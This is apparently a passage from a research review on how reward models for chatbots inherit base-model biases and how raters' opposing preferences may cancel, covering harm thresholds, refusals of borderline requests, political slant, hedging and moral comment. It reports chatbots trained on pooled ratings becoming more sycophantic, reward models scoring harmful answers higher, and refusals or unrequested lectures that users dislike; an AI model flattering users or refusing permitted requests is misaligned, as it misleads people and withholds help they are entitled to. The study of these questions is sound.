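Developers build a reward model from a language model, called its base model, which already has leanings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma models did, and words about relationships lower. One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same comparisons. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama model to variations of "Freedom".

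The team then trained its own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start of training. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed early and then changed little over the last two-thirds of training. About 100,000 comparisons or more seemed necessary to mitigate it, and even 100,000 did not close the gap between models based on Qwen and those based on Llama or Gemma. Two public reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities.

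These experiments mostly tested one-word answers and did not test properties on which raters disagree. Cancellation should give some protection against inherited leanings. A win rate of 50 per cent is evidence for a weight of zero, so contested pairs push an inherited leaning towards zero just as indifferent raters' choices would. The protection depends on how many pairs contain answers that differ in the property. Even a very large dataset may have few pairs in which one answer takes a side on the death penalty and the other does not.

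Where the leaning survives, the base model affects the policy through both the reference probabilities in the policy formula and the score. Christian and colleagues point out that work on the penalty addresses only half of this problem.

### Small biases that decide near-ties

A weight that is statistically indistinguishable from zero can still have a large effect, because the policy formula divides the score by β. Suppose a dataset contains only 100 pairs in which one answer takes a side and the other doesn't, and raters are evenly split over which they prefer. The learned weight then has a standard error of 0.2. If it comes out at +0.2 and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of taking a side by e². A policy that took a side in half its answers would then do so in 88 per cent of them, entirely because of sampling error.

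Other biases are systematic. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters tend to prefer familiar, predictable text. They used base models to measure how predictable each answer was in 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a public dataset of ratings. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. When an answer's predictability relative to the other was one standard deviation above average rather than one below, it was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating, depending on the base model.

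If the reward includes raters' shared taste for conventional wording with strength α, the policy formula raises each reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose there are only two possible answers, equally good, with reference probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent. If α equals β, the power is 2 and the probabilities become 69 and 31 per cent. If α is four times β, they become 88 and 12 per cent. So when raters' views on a property cancel, this shared taste can determine which version the policy gives.

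Some of this apparent taste for typical text may be a preference for better writing, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. The paper also finds that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. This is some evidence against a loop in which each generation of AI judges favours typical text more than the last.

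Models do not always lose variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that, on some datasets, some models produce more varied text than the texts they should match. But this result concerns training on example texts, and the same paper cites evidence that training on preferences reduces variety.

### When indifference is fair

If people are evenly split over a property, a weight of zero may be right. Shirali and colleagues, who favour averaging people's rewards, extend the policy formula to a mixed population by replacing the single score with the average reward. If two equal groups score the property at +2 and −2, the average is zero, so the best single policy keeps otherwise equal answers in the same proportions as the reference policy. Any other weight would count one group's preferences more than the other's.

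This argument applies even to drift. If a caveat helps half the users exactly as much as it bothers the other half, the total benefit is the same whether caveats appear in 30 or 45 per cent of answers. By that standard, the rise in the caveat example did no harm.

Two chatbots can provide the same total benefit but distribute it very differently. One that takes a side in 3 per cent of its answers gives people who oppose taking sides nearly everything they want, while one that does so in 97 per cent does the same for people who favour it. In either case the losing camp can reasonably object, especially if the outcome depended on which answers happened to be longer or which base model the company used.

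An even split in raters' choices justifies indifference only if the benefits to each side also cancel out. If one side has more at stake, ignoring the property does less good than following that side's preference. Raters may also be evenly split when the chatbot's users are not. And some properties should be judged by more than preference: a chatbot should be accurate even if half the raters like it to agree with their factual mistakes.

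Finally, the argument holds only if the chatbot must treat everyone alike. Suppose half of users gain 2 when the chatbot takes a side and the other half lose 2. If the chatbot can't tell the two groups apart, the average gain is zero however often it takes a side. If users can tell it whether they want its opinion, it can take a side only for those who do, for an average gain of 1 per person. If all users were indifferent, letting them choose would gain nothing.

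## Refusals, harm and offensive language

Raters' opposite preferences can cancel in theory, and developers need to know which properties this puts at risk in practice. Researchers have studied rater disagreement most closely in safety work, where developers must decide what counts as harmful or offensive and which requests a chatbot should refuse.

### Four questions about any candidate property

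A developer can screen a property by asking four questions:

1. Do some raters want more of it and others less, or do they all want the same thing to different degrees?
2. Are the two sides near balance, counting both their share of the choices and how consistently they choose?
3. Do the answers that raters compare differ in this property?
4. Would it matter if the reward model ignored it?

The first three questions are tests for cancellation, and the last is for judging whether a case is worth pursuing. For example, raters might split evenly over whether a list needs a comma before "and", but few people would lose anything if a reward model ignored that comma.

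Most studies of rater disagreement compare the average ratings of demographic groups. These comparisons are evidence only about which answer each group prefers, and weak evidence even of that. Suppose one rater gives two answers harm scores of 5 and 3 out of 5, and another gives the same answers 3 and 1. Their averages are two points apart, yet both would choose the second answer. They differ only in how harmful they find the answers, so their preferences cannot cancel out.

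Harm scales also can't show that a rater wants the content being rated. They usually run from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful", so a rater who enjoys swearing and a rater who doesn't mind it both give the lowest score. When these studies find only that some groups object more than others, the scale is part of the reason.

Raters whose opposing preferences cancel out also need not belong to different demographic groups. If half the women and half the men in a rater pool favoured a property and the rest opposed it, comparing women with men would show no difference.

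### Thresholds for harm

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected unusually many safety ratings for each conversation. They recruited 123 Americans to judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They removed 19 raters for poor work, and the remaining 104 had each judged every conversation on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's overall rating was unsafe. Just over 60 per cent of the ratings were safe, 33 per cent unsafe and 6 per cent unsure.

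The paper compares ethnic groups by how much the members of each group agree with one another. Latine raters agreed significantly more than other groups on one measure, and white raters did on two others. Members of a group can agree with one another without disagreeing with other groups, so these results don't show which way each group's preferences lean.

The crowd's majority judgement differed from the safety expert's on 34 per cent of the conversations. Only the expert judged the conversation unsafe in 30 per cent, and only the crowd did in 4 per cent. Opposite standards should have produced many disagreements in both directions, so the lopsided split suggests that the experts mostly had a lower threshold for harm.

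Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, looked for group differences in judgements of AI-generated images. They recruited 637 raters in nearly equal numbers from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity, and raters from at least 20 of these groups scored each of 1,000 images. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater was 0.57, and the probability that a rater from the youngest generation gave a higher score than one from the oldest was 0.503. When raters judged how harmful other people would find the image, the probabilities fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for ethnicity. The group differences were small even though the researchers had deliberately favoured images on which earlier raters had split evenly, which should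 exaggerate disagreement.

Small average differences could hide groups that rank harms in different orders. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, checked this with the same images, using trained raters' verdicts as a reference. They measured whether each step up a group's harm scale made an "unsafe" verdict more likely, and whether the group separated safe images from unsafe ones overall. Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the first measure but about as well as other groups on the second. When the researchers instead used the rest of the crowd as the reference, Black groups matched it least on both measures. This suggests that Black groups weigh some harms differently, but it doesn't show that they rank harms in reverse order.

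Studies that compare cultures come closer to finding opposite verdicts. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analysed eight safety datasets and sorted countries into four quadrants by whether their people hold more traditional or more secular values and whether they value survival or self-expression more. An item counted as culturally sensitive if exactly one quadrant probably had a majority that judged it unsafe. In most of the datasets, about 10 per cent of items met this test. For example, a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church offended none of the eight raters from the secular, self-expressive quadrant and all five from the traditional, self-expressive one.

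The test is lenient, however. If two of a quadrant's three raters call an item unsafe, the method puts the chance of a real unsafe majority in that quadrant at 69 per cent. The cut-off is 50 per cent, so those two votes are enough to flag the item when everyone else clearly considers it safe. With a cut-off of 70 per cent, only about 3 per cent of items remain.

A second DICES collection, with 990 conversations and raters in the United States and India, helps distinguish differences in strictness from opposite standards. Saakyan and colleagues flagged 130 of its conversations. Of these, 107 were unsafe only to the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant and 23 only to the secular, self-expressive one. If the two quadrants differed only in strictness, all 130 should have been unsafe to the same one. The 23 exceptions may reflect real differences in what people find harmful, or chance.

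Across the eight datasets, age, gender and ethnicity accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation between raters, and cultural background for a similar share. Most of the variation therefore lies between individuals with similar backgrounds. The variation is in how harshly each person rates in general, not in which answers they prefer.

### Models trained on different groups' ratings

These studies only analysed ratings. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also trained models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate five chatbot answers each to gender-related prompts. The raters scored each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did.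 Conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black raters rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than white raters did.

The team then used DPO to train separate models on different groups' ratings, repeated this with seven base models, and had another AI model score the results. The choice of raters had a small but measurable effect. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and using white raters' ratings instead of Black raters' raised it by 0.046.

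Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with a model without that training. This is about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. If the groups had wanted opposite things, pooling their ratings should have left toxicity roughly unchanged.

Ali and colleagues also tried several ways of handling disagreement. Averaging the ratings of each answer worked almost as well as keeping them all, with a reduction of 0.229. The reduction was 0.158 with majority voting and 0.039 when they used only answers on which all raters agreed. This is good evidence against cancellation on toxicity, because including the disputed ratings strengthened the training signal. But some of the advantage may come from having more data. Raters gave different scores in about 85 per cent of cases, so requiring full agreement discards most of the answers.

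### Offensive language and dialect

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined raters' beliefs as well as their demographics. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 social media posts: five that expressed prejudice against Black people, five in African American English and five that contained swearing. In the other, 173 Americans rated 571 posts, with six raters for each post. Questionnaires measured attitudes such as support for free speech, traditionalism and racist beliefs.

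In the 15-post study, raters with higher scores for racist beliefs found the prejudiced posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). More conservative raters did too, though the correlations were weaker (−0.37 and −0.44). These associations are strong, but they don't show that anyone approved of the posts. Black raters gave the posts an average offensiveness of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters 3.59, so both groups found them clearly offensive. A reward model trained on these raters' choices would penalise such language, though perhaps less than the people it targets would want.

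The associations for African American English were in the opposite direction and much weaker. Raters with higher scores for racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call these posts racist, but the correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts. In the 571-post study, conservative raters judged dialect posts somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did, although some of those posts also contained swearing or slurs.

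Raters with higher scores for racist beliefs were therefore more lenient than others towards prejudiced posts and slightly harsher towards posts in dialect. If both effects were large enough, these raters would disagree with the others about whether a prejudiced post was worse than one in dialect. Correlations within each kind of post can't show whether they would. Developers also seldom need raters to choose between a racist answer and one in dialect.

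Swearing is a better candidate for a property on which raters' opposing preferences cancel out. Traditionalist raters found the posts with swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25), as did conservative raters (0.17). Some people like a chatbot that swears, but an offensiveness scale doesn't measure that. A study would have to ask people whether they prefer an answer with swearing or one without.

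The choice of statistical method affects how large the group differences appear. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language with more than 8,000 raters and 205,000 ratings in total. Once their model accounted for how harshly each person rates in general, no rater characteristic had a reliable effect of its own in the two datasets they analysed in full, although earlier work on one of them had reported such effects. The wording of the texts mattered more, and its effect sometimes depended on who was reading. In one dataset, for instance, hateful words affected older raters' judgements more than younger raters'.

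Disagreement about dialect can also produce a penalty instead of cancelling out. If 30 per cent of raters put a weight of −1 on dialect and the others don't mind it, answers in dialect win 43 per cent of their comparisons and the pooled weight is about −0.28. The reward model then penalises dialect even though most raters are indifferent to it, and a weight of zero would have been better. In most comparisons, however, neither answer will be in dialect. Even if the user writes in African American English, both answers have the same prompt, so it gives neither an advantage.

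Sap and colleagues found a possible lean towards one group of raters in Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. For prejudiced posts, the detector's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low, a difference just short of statistical significance. Such a lean would suggest majority override or a skewed rater pool rather than cancellation.

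### Refusing borderline requests

Refusing a request usually makes the response safer but less useful. Raters who agree that harm is bad and usefulness is good can therefore still have opposite preferences about refusing if some of them give more weight to harm than others do.

Suppose a user asks a borderline question about medicines. Every rater values the usefulness of a full answer at +2 compared with a refusal, but cautious raters subtract 3.5 for the risk of harm and relaxed raters subtract 0.5. Cautious raters therefore score answering at −1.5 and relaxed raters at +1.5. If the two groups are equally large, the pooled weight on answering is zero.

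The balance depends on the request's risk. If the risk were half as great, both camps would prefer the full answer and the pooled weight would be about +0.88. If it were twice as great, the camps' weights would be −5 and +1 and the pooled weight would be about −0.54. The camps' preferences would therefore cancel only for requests of moderate risk. A developer who tests the reward model only on plainly harmless and plainly dangerous requests will see sensible behaviour and miss the problem.

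People seem to agree more about how a chatbot should refuse than about whether it should. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) distinguishes five kinds of response: a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection, general information that the user cannot act on, and full compliance. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises user studies in which people judged bare refusals more harshly than replies that explained, redirected or offered safe general information. If most raters share this dislike, a reward model trained on their pooled choices can learn to score bare refusals lower. But average reactions to refusal styles don't show how people divide over whether to refuse at all.

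Forcing raters to choose between answers can also exaggerate their disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts on value-laden topics. Each prompt had three answers, one intended to agree, one to disagree and one to take a balanced position. Three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not, without having to pick the best one. For 79 per cent of prompts, at least two answers won majority approval.

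That figure does not by itself show that participants agreed about particular answers. They accepted 65 per cent of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would give about 80 per cent of prompts two or more approved answers. The high acceptance rate is still informative, because people who would accept either answer may make opposite choices when they have to pick one, and they lose little if those choices cancel out. For refusals, a developer should therefore ask raters whether they would accept each answer as well as which one they prefer.

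### Pooling helpfulness and harmlessness labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues come closest to demonstrating cancellation directly. They used the public Anthropic dataset, in which one half compares answers for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both.

The researchers then gave each model test pairs, each with one safe and one harmful answer to the same prompt, and counted how often the model scored the harmful answer higher. To check usefulness, they also measured how often each model agreed with raters about which of two answers to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

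| Labels used in training | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels was almost seven times as likely to prefer the harmful answer as one trained on harmlessness labels alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain that the harmful answers were generally more helpful than the safe ones, which were refusals, so the helpfulness labels often raised the harmful answers' scores. The model trained on both kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness.

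Even so, the two kinds of label did not cancel completely. The pooled model still preferred the safe answer in three-quarters of the pairs, whereas a model with no leaning would do so in about half. The harmlessness model chose the safe answer almost every time, while the helpfulness model favoured the harmful answer in about half the pairs. The midpoint of those two models' rates of preferring the harmful answer is 28 per cent, close to the pooled model's rate of about a quarter. The pooled result looks more like a strong preference diluted by other labels than like cancellation. The percentages count only which answer scored higher, so they do not show how close the scores were.

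More importantly, the opposition came from two sets of instructions, not two groups of people. Anthropic's dataset contained about equal numbers of both kinds of label because of how the company collected them. Raters with different views have no such reason to split evenly. A developer can also avoid this problem by recording which instruction applied and training separate models. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention that raters might interpret one instruction differently, with some judging mainly by helpfulness and others by safety. The conflict would then be between people, and separating the data by instruction would not resolve it.

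The researchers also trained reward models that gave each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, differences between answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the pooled data. The remaining variation reflects inconsistency in the labels, so the models detected signs of a conflict without access to the instructions.

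When the team ranked answers by a score near the bottom of each range, the share of harmful preferences fell from 30.5 to 20.3 per cent in that version and from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent in another. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points in the first version and stayed the same in the second.

### Verdicts

| Property | Opposite directions? | Near balance? | Do compared answers differ? | Would its loss matter? | Verdict |
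|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing borderline requests | Plausible, because people weigh harm and usefulness differently | Possible at middling risk; nobody has measured the camps | Often | Yes | A serious candidate |
| Threshold for harm | Mostly a difference of degree | Unknown for the few items with opposite verdicts | Yes, in safety data | Yes | Unlikely to cancel; a majority may override a cultural minority |
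| Racist language | A difference of degree | Does not arise while all groups object | Only if developers include such answers | Yes | Unlikely to cancel |
| Swearing | Plausible, but harm scales cannot detect it | Unknown | Sometimes | Usually only a little | Possible, with low stakes |
| Dialect | No evidence of it | Unknown | Rarely | Zero may be the best weight | Unlikely to cancel; an unwanted penalty is the greater risk |

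Refusals deserve the most attention. They appear among contested pairs in real preference data, and raters favor them in some datasets but penalize them in others. None of these studies measured how many people hold each preference, so a developer would need repeated choices from the same raters on requests of moderate risk to confirm that opposing preferences cancel out.

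## Political stance, moral values, candour and tone

People usually prefer the same answer even when they disagree about how harmful it is. But they may want opposite things on politics, religion and the way a chatbot talks, so these properties are better candidates for cancellation. The same four screening questions apply to them.

### The PRISM studies

The PRISM collection of chatbot feedback covers many such subjects. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial where they live. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening question in about 50 words. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

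Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities. Nearly all wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They agreed far less on whether a chatbot should reflect their values, where the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26. A low score could equally mean that someone didn't care whether a chatbot shared their values or that they preferred it not to, so the spread alone doesn't show whether participants wanted conflicting things.

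Opposite preferences are hard to find in the ratings because participants wrote their own questions, so two people rarely judged the same answers. Kirk and colleagues found some clusters of near-identical questions, such as one in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed when the question was the same. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's favourite among four, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

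Two years later, 530 of the participants returned for a follow-up. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had used the original ratings to train two versions of a small Llama model. The pooled version learned from everyone's choices. The personalised version also received a code for each rater, so it could learn what that person liked. Participants talked with both, with the original model, and with a version given only a written description of them. They did not know which was which.

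Participants rated the personalised version 5.8 points out of 100 above the original model and the pooled version 4.3 points above it, so pooled training delivered about three-quarters of the improvement. The gap between the two versions should have been much larger if pooling often destroyed strong preferences. This is good evidence that cancellation does not harm much of ordinary chatbot use.

It is still possible on particular topics. The personalised version learned from only about 46 ratings per person, spread over whatever topics that person had chosen. The pooled version could infer some of the differences between people from how they worded their questions. Part of its gain came from writing longer answers, which people with very different views may all reward. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled version lost more of its lead than the personalised one did.

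### Political slant

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, came closer to a direct test. They chose 20 issues on which Americans are deeply divided, such as abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy, and collected 200 questions about them from Reddit. Five AI models answered in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph.

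Then 7,434 participants each stated their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each. The researchers converted agreement with "I approve of this AI response" into a score from 0 to 1, so that each step on the five-point scale counts for 0.25. GPT-5.4's answers received these averages:

| Answer | Raters on the conservative side | Raters on the liberal side | Average if the sides are equal |
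|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

People on both the conservative and liberal sides of an issue scored their own side's answer 0.27 higher than the other side's. With equal numbers on each side, the two answers tie on average, as in the company's death-penalty case. If 60 per cent of the raters were on the liberal side, the liberal answer would lead by about 0.05, a fifth of each side's preference.

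These figures are average ratings of single answers, and no rater in the study chose between two answers to the same question. Stray and colleagues also chose divisive issues and had answers written specifically to be one-sided. In everyday data, a rater would more often compare a mildly liberal answer with a balanced one. Based on the table, conservative raters would prefer the balanced answer by 0.08, and liberal raters would prefer the mildly liberal one by 0.03. These preferences are again in opposite directions, but they are weak and unequal.

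A developer who compares Democrats with Republicans could miss some of the split, because participants' positions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether they were liberal or conservative on other issues. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by asking each person about the issue itself.

Democrats and Republicans can both tell which way an answer leans. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. More than 10,000 Americans judged the slant of answers that 24 models had given to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, they perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. Both groups agreed on this, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. When raters give a slanted answer opposite ratings, then, the reason is unlikely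 to be confusion about which way it leans.

Public reward models have shown a political preference, although an even split among raters would predict none. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used three of these models, all trained on standard preference datasets, to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements matched by topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

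The researchers also estimated the lean on each of 15 topics. Adding each topic's coefficient to the general one puts left-leaning statements ahead by about 1.4 points of reward on climate change and on animal rights, and by about 0.5 on the death penalty. Only taxation came out near zero, with right-leaning statements ahead by about 0.1, which is small compared with the standard errors of 0.14 and 0.18 on the two coefficients. Taxation would be a sensible topic to check for opposing preferences that cancel out, though indifferent raters would produce the same result.

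A reward model can lean left even if most of its raters do not. Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing political content from the data. These models still favoured left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers could not fully explain this. The reward models may have inherited some of the lean from the underlying language models.

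When raters' political preferences cancel out, a reward model can also learn to favour answers that agree with the user. The wording of a political question often reveals the user's side. In PRISM-X, participants gave higher ratings to sycophantic answers, meaning those that flattered them or agreed too much. Each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale added about 2.3 points to an answer's rating. Both trained versions became more sycophantic than the models without that training. A policy trained this way could lean left for one user and right for another, and show no slant on average.

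### Taking a stand or giving both sides

The company's invented raters either want a straight opinion or object to one, regardless of what the opinion is. The participants in the study by Stray and colleagues cared a lot about which opinion it was. On average, they preferred their own side's answer to the balanced one by 0.06, and the balanced one to the other side's answer by 0.21.

Liberals and conservatives who can't predict which side a chatbot will take should therefore both prefer balance. A reward model trained on their choices would probably learn to favour balanced answers. So although raters' preferences for opposite political slants can cancel out, their preference for neutrality mostly doesn't.

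When raters' opposing political preferences cancel out, showing them some balanced answers can limit the damage. A reward model that is indifferent between left and right can then still push the policy towards presenting both sides. Each of the 20 issues had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. Stray and colleagues define the most neutral answer as one that has nearly equal approval from both sides and that cannot be replaced by another answer to raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The balanced answer fit this definition best on 60 per cent of the issues.

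*AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by Hall, describes an even stronger taste for neutrality. In Hall's study with Westwood and Grimmer, Democrats and Republicans each rated answers slanted their own way higher than the other party did, but both parties and independents gave their highest quality ratings to unslanted answers. But the participants judged which answers were slanted, and people may not notice a slant they agree with. Stray and colleagues chose the slant of each answer before it was written, and found that people liked their own side's answer best. Their figures are probably the better guide to what raters would choose.

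Some people object to balance. One participant disliked a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Liberals' approval of an answer on cutting police budgets fell by 14 per cent when it gave both sides instead of only theirs. Another participant praised an answer on gun control for stating its view immediately and without softening it. The preferences of raters like these could cancel out on a particular issue, and the averages for each side would hide this.

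### Hedging and admitted uncertainty

PRISM-X includes a measure close to the company's case. Kirk and colleagues had an AI model score each conversation for "opinionatedness", or how far the chatbot committed to clear positions instead of hedging. They then estimated how this and three other traits affected participants' ratings, with length held constant. Opinionatedness had no detectable effect, while an extra point for specific, tailored content added 4.9 points to a rating. In a separate analysis of which chatbot participants ranked first, each extra point of opinionatedness raised a chatbot's odds of coming first by about 7 per cent.

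The near-zero effect on ratings could mean that people don't mind either way, or that some want clear positions and others dislike them. Topics could also offset each other, since the conversations ranged from anything at all to emotional wellbeing, and people may want a firm answer about a recipe but a cautious one about a divorce. Researchers can't tell from the published average which explanation is right, but the dataset links every rating to a participant, so they could check whether raters have opposite slopes. After training, the models were slightly less opinionated, by 0.11 points out of ten.

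People seem to react differently to different kinds of caution. In the original PRISM data, phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered an answer's score, and an outright refusal lowered it more. But Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that people rated answers higher when the researchers had told the model to be neutral. Those answers used more words such as "complex" and "careful". Raters may dislike a chatbot that declines to engage but like one that explains why a question is hard.

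All these measures mix reluctance to give an opinion with doubt about facts. A chatbot that isn't sure whether two medicines are safe together should say so, whether or not people think it should share opinions on gun control. One rater might mark that admission down as unhelpful, while another marks it up as honest. If their choices cancelled, the reward model would not reward the policy for warning users that an answer might be wrong. That would be a serious loss, so willingness to admit factual doubt should be tested separately, on questions where the chatbot has good reason to be unsure.

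### Facts that divide people by party

Cancellation would be especially harmful if it removed the reward for a true statement. Suppose one answer includes an accurate fact that embarrasses a party, and a rival answer leaves it out. Every rater gives accuracy a weight of +1. Raters from the party the fact helps add 3, and raters from the party it embarrasses subtract 3, so the two groups' weights are +4 and −2. With equal numbers from each party, the pooled weight is about 0.2.

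The weight stays above zero in this example because everyone has some preference for accuracy and the partisan feelings are equally strong, but the reward for accuracy falls by four-fifths. If the embarrassed party makes 60 per cent of the choices, the weight becomes about −0.14, and the reward model slightly penalises the truth. This effect might be weaker if the reward model generalises a preference for accuracy from undisputed facts, but it is uncertain how well that would work.

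The idea that raters split over true statements in this way is still a conjecture. Stray and colleagues deliberately left factual disputes out of their study. They would ask whether someone favours carbon taxes, for example, but not whether the climate is changing. Fulay and colleagues scored statements of political opinion. In 2025, Hall told Harrison that the team planned to test questions with clear factual answers, and suggested that people might see bias even in a chatbot with a just-the-facts tone.

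The closest evidence concerns trust in news. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) ran two experiments with 705 people in the United States. Participants rated their trust in true and false political headlines, discussed each headline with a fact-checking chatbot, and rated it again. The researchers made the chatbot lean left or right through both its instructions and the news outlets it could search.

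The chatbot's correct fact-checks lowered trust in false headlines and raised trust in true ones, even when its politics differed from the participant's. Politics mattered only for some true headlines that were politically distant from the participant, where a chatbot that was also distant raised trust less. Trust therefore shifted in the same direction by different amounts, which is evidence against people's reactions cancelling out.

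It isn't strong evidence that raters reward accuracy, though. Participants also changed their trust when the chatbot was wrong or reached no conclusion, so they may have just believed what it told them. A person can also accept an unwelcome correction and still give the answer a poor rating.

People's political party affects how accurate they think a headline is. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, a 2026 comparison of human and AI judgements, found that people rated politically neutral headlines as most accurate, then headlines that suited their own side, then those that suited the other side. The same bias could make raters disagree about AI answers. To test whether it outweighs their preference for accuracy, researchers would need to show raters a true but unwelcome answer and a pleasant one that is false or evasive.

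Some disputes over facts have a simpler cause, which is that the question is ambiguous. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, which people may date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Raters who chose different years would not be disagreeing about what happened, and an answer that explained both dates could satisfy them all.

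### Religious, traditional and secular values

Opinion surveys make it seem obvious that raters' opposing preferences on these values would cancel out. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey that asked young Malaysians whether the state should keep its privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) or treat people equally regardless of race and religion. Overall, 49 per cent favoured the privileges and 48 per cent favoured equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73 per cent favoured the privileges, while 65 per cent of respondents from East Malaysia favoured equal treatment.

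But an even split in opinion doesn't show how people would rate a chatbot's answers. Someone with a firm view on the privileges may be happy with an answer that explains the case for each policy. The Malaysians who judged chatbot answers for Chua and colleagues often accepted more than one answer to a question. The Americans who disagreed about policy still approved of the same balanced answers.

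Abortion may be an exception. People on the conservative side of the issue approved of the balanced answer 26 per cent less than of the answer that argued their own side. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to people's dislike of seeing the opposing case included at all. If raters on the liberal side felt the same, a conservative and a liberal answer could receive equal reward, and a balanced answer little more.

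There is less direct evidence about religion. Only fourteen PRISM participants asked whether God exists, too few to show how large or even a split would be. A global pool of raters would probably not be balanced either, since the PRISM sample was varied but contained only English speakers and was disproportionately Western and educated. If developers recruit raters in a similar way, the more common view may override the other.

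### Moral comment on a request

If a user asks for help hiding an expensive purchase from a spouse and the chatbot adds a sentence about honesty in marriage, some people would welcome the reminder and others would resent it. The evidence for these opposite preferences is indirect.

Participants in the study by Stray and colleagues explained in their own words what they liked and disliked about answers to political questions. Some praised answers for framing an argument in terms of fairness and individual rights, while others complained that weighing costs and benefits on a moral problem felt dehumanising. Moral argument is part of the subject in political questions, so these reactions may not carry over to moral lectures that nobody asked for. If raters treat such lectures as they treat partial refusals, most will mark them down, and the reward model will give lecturing a clearly negative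 weight.

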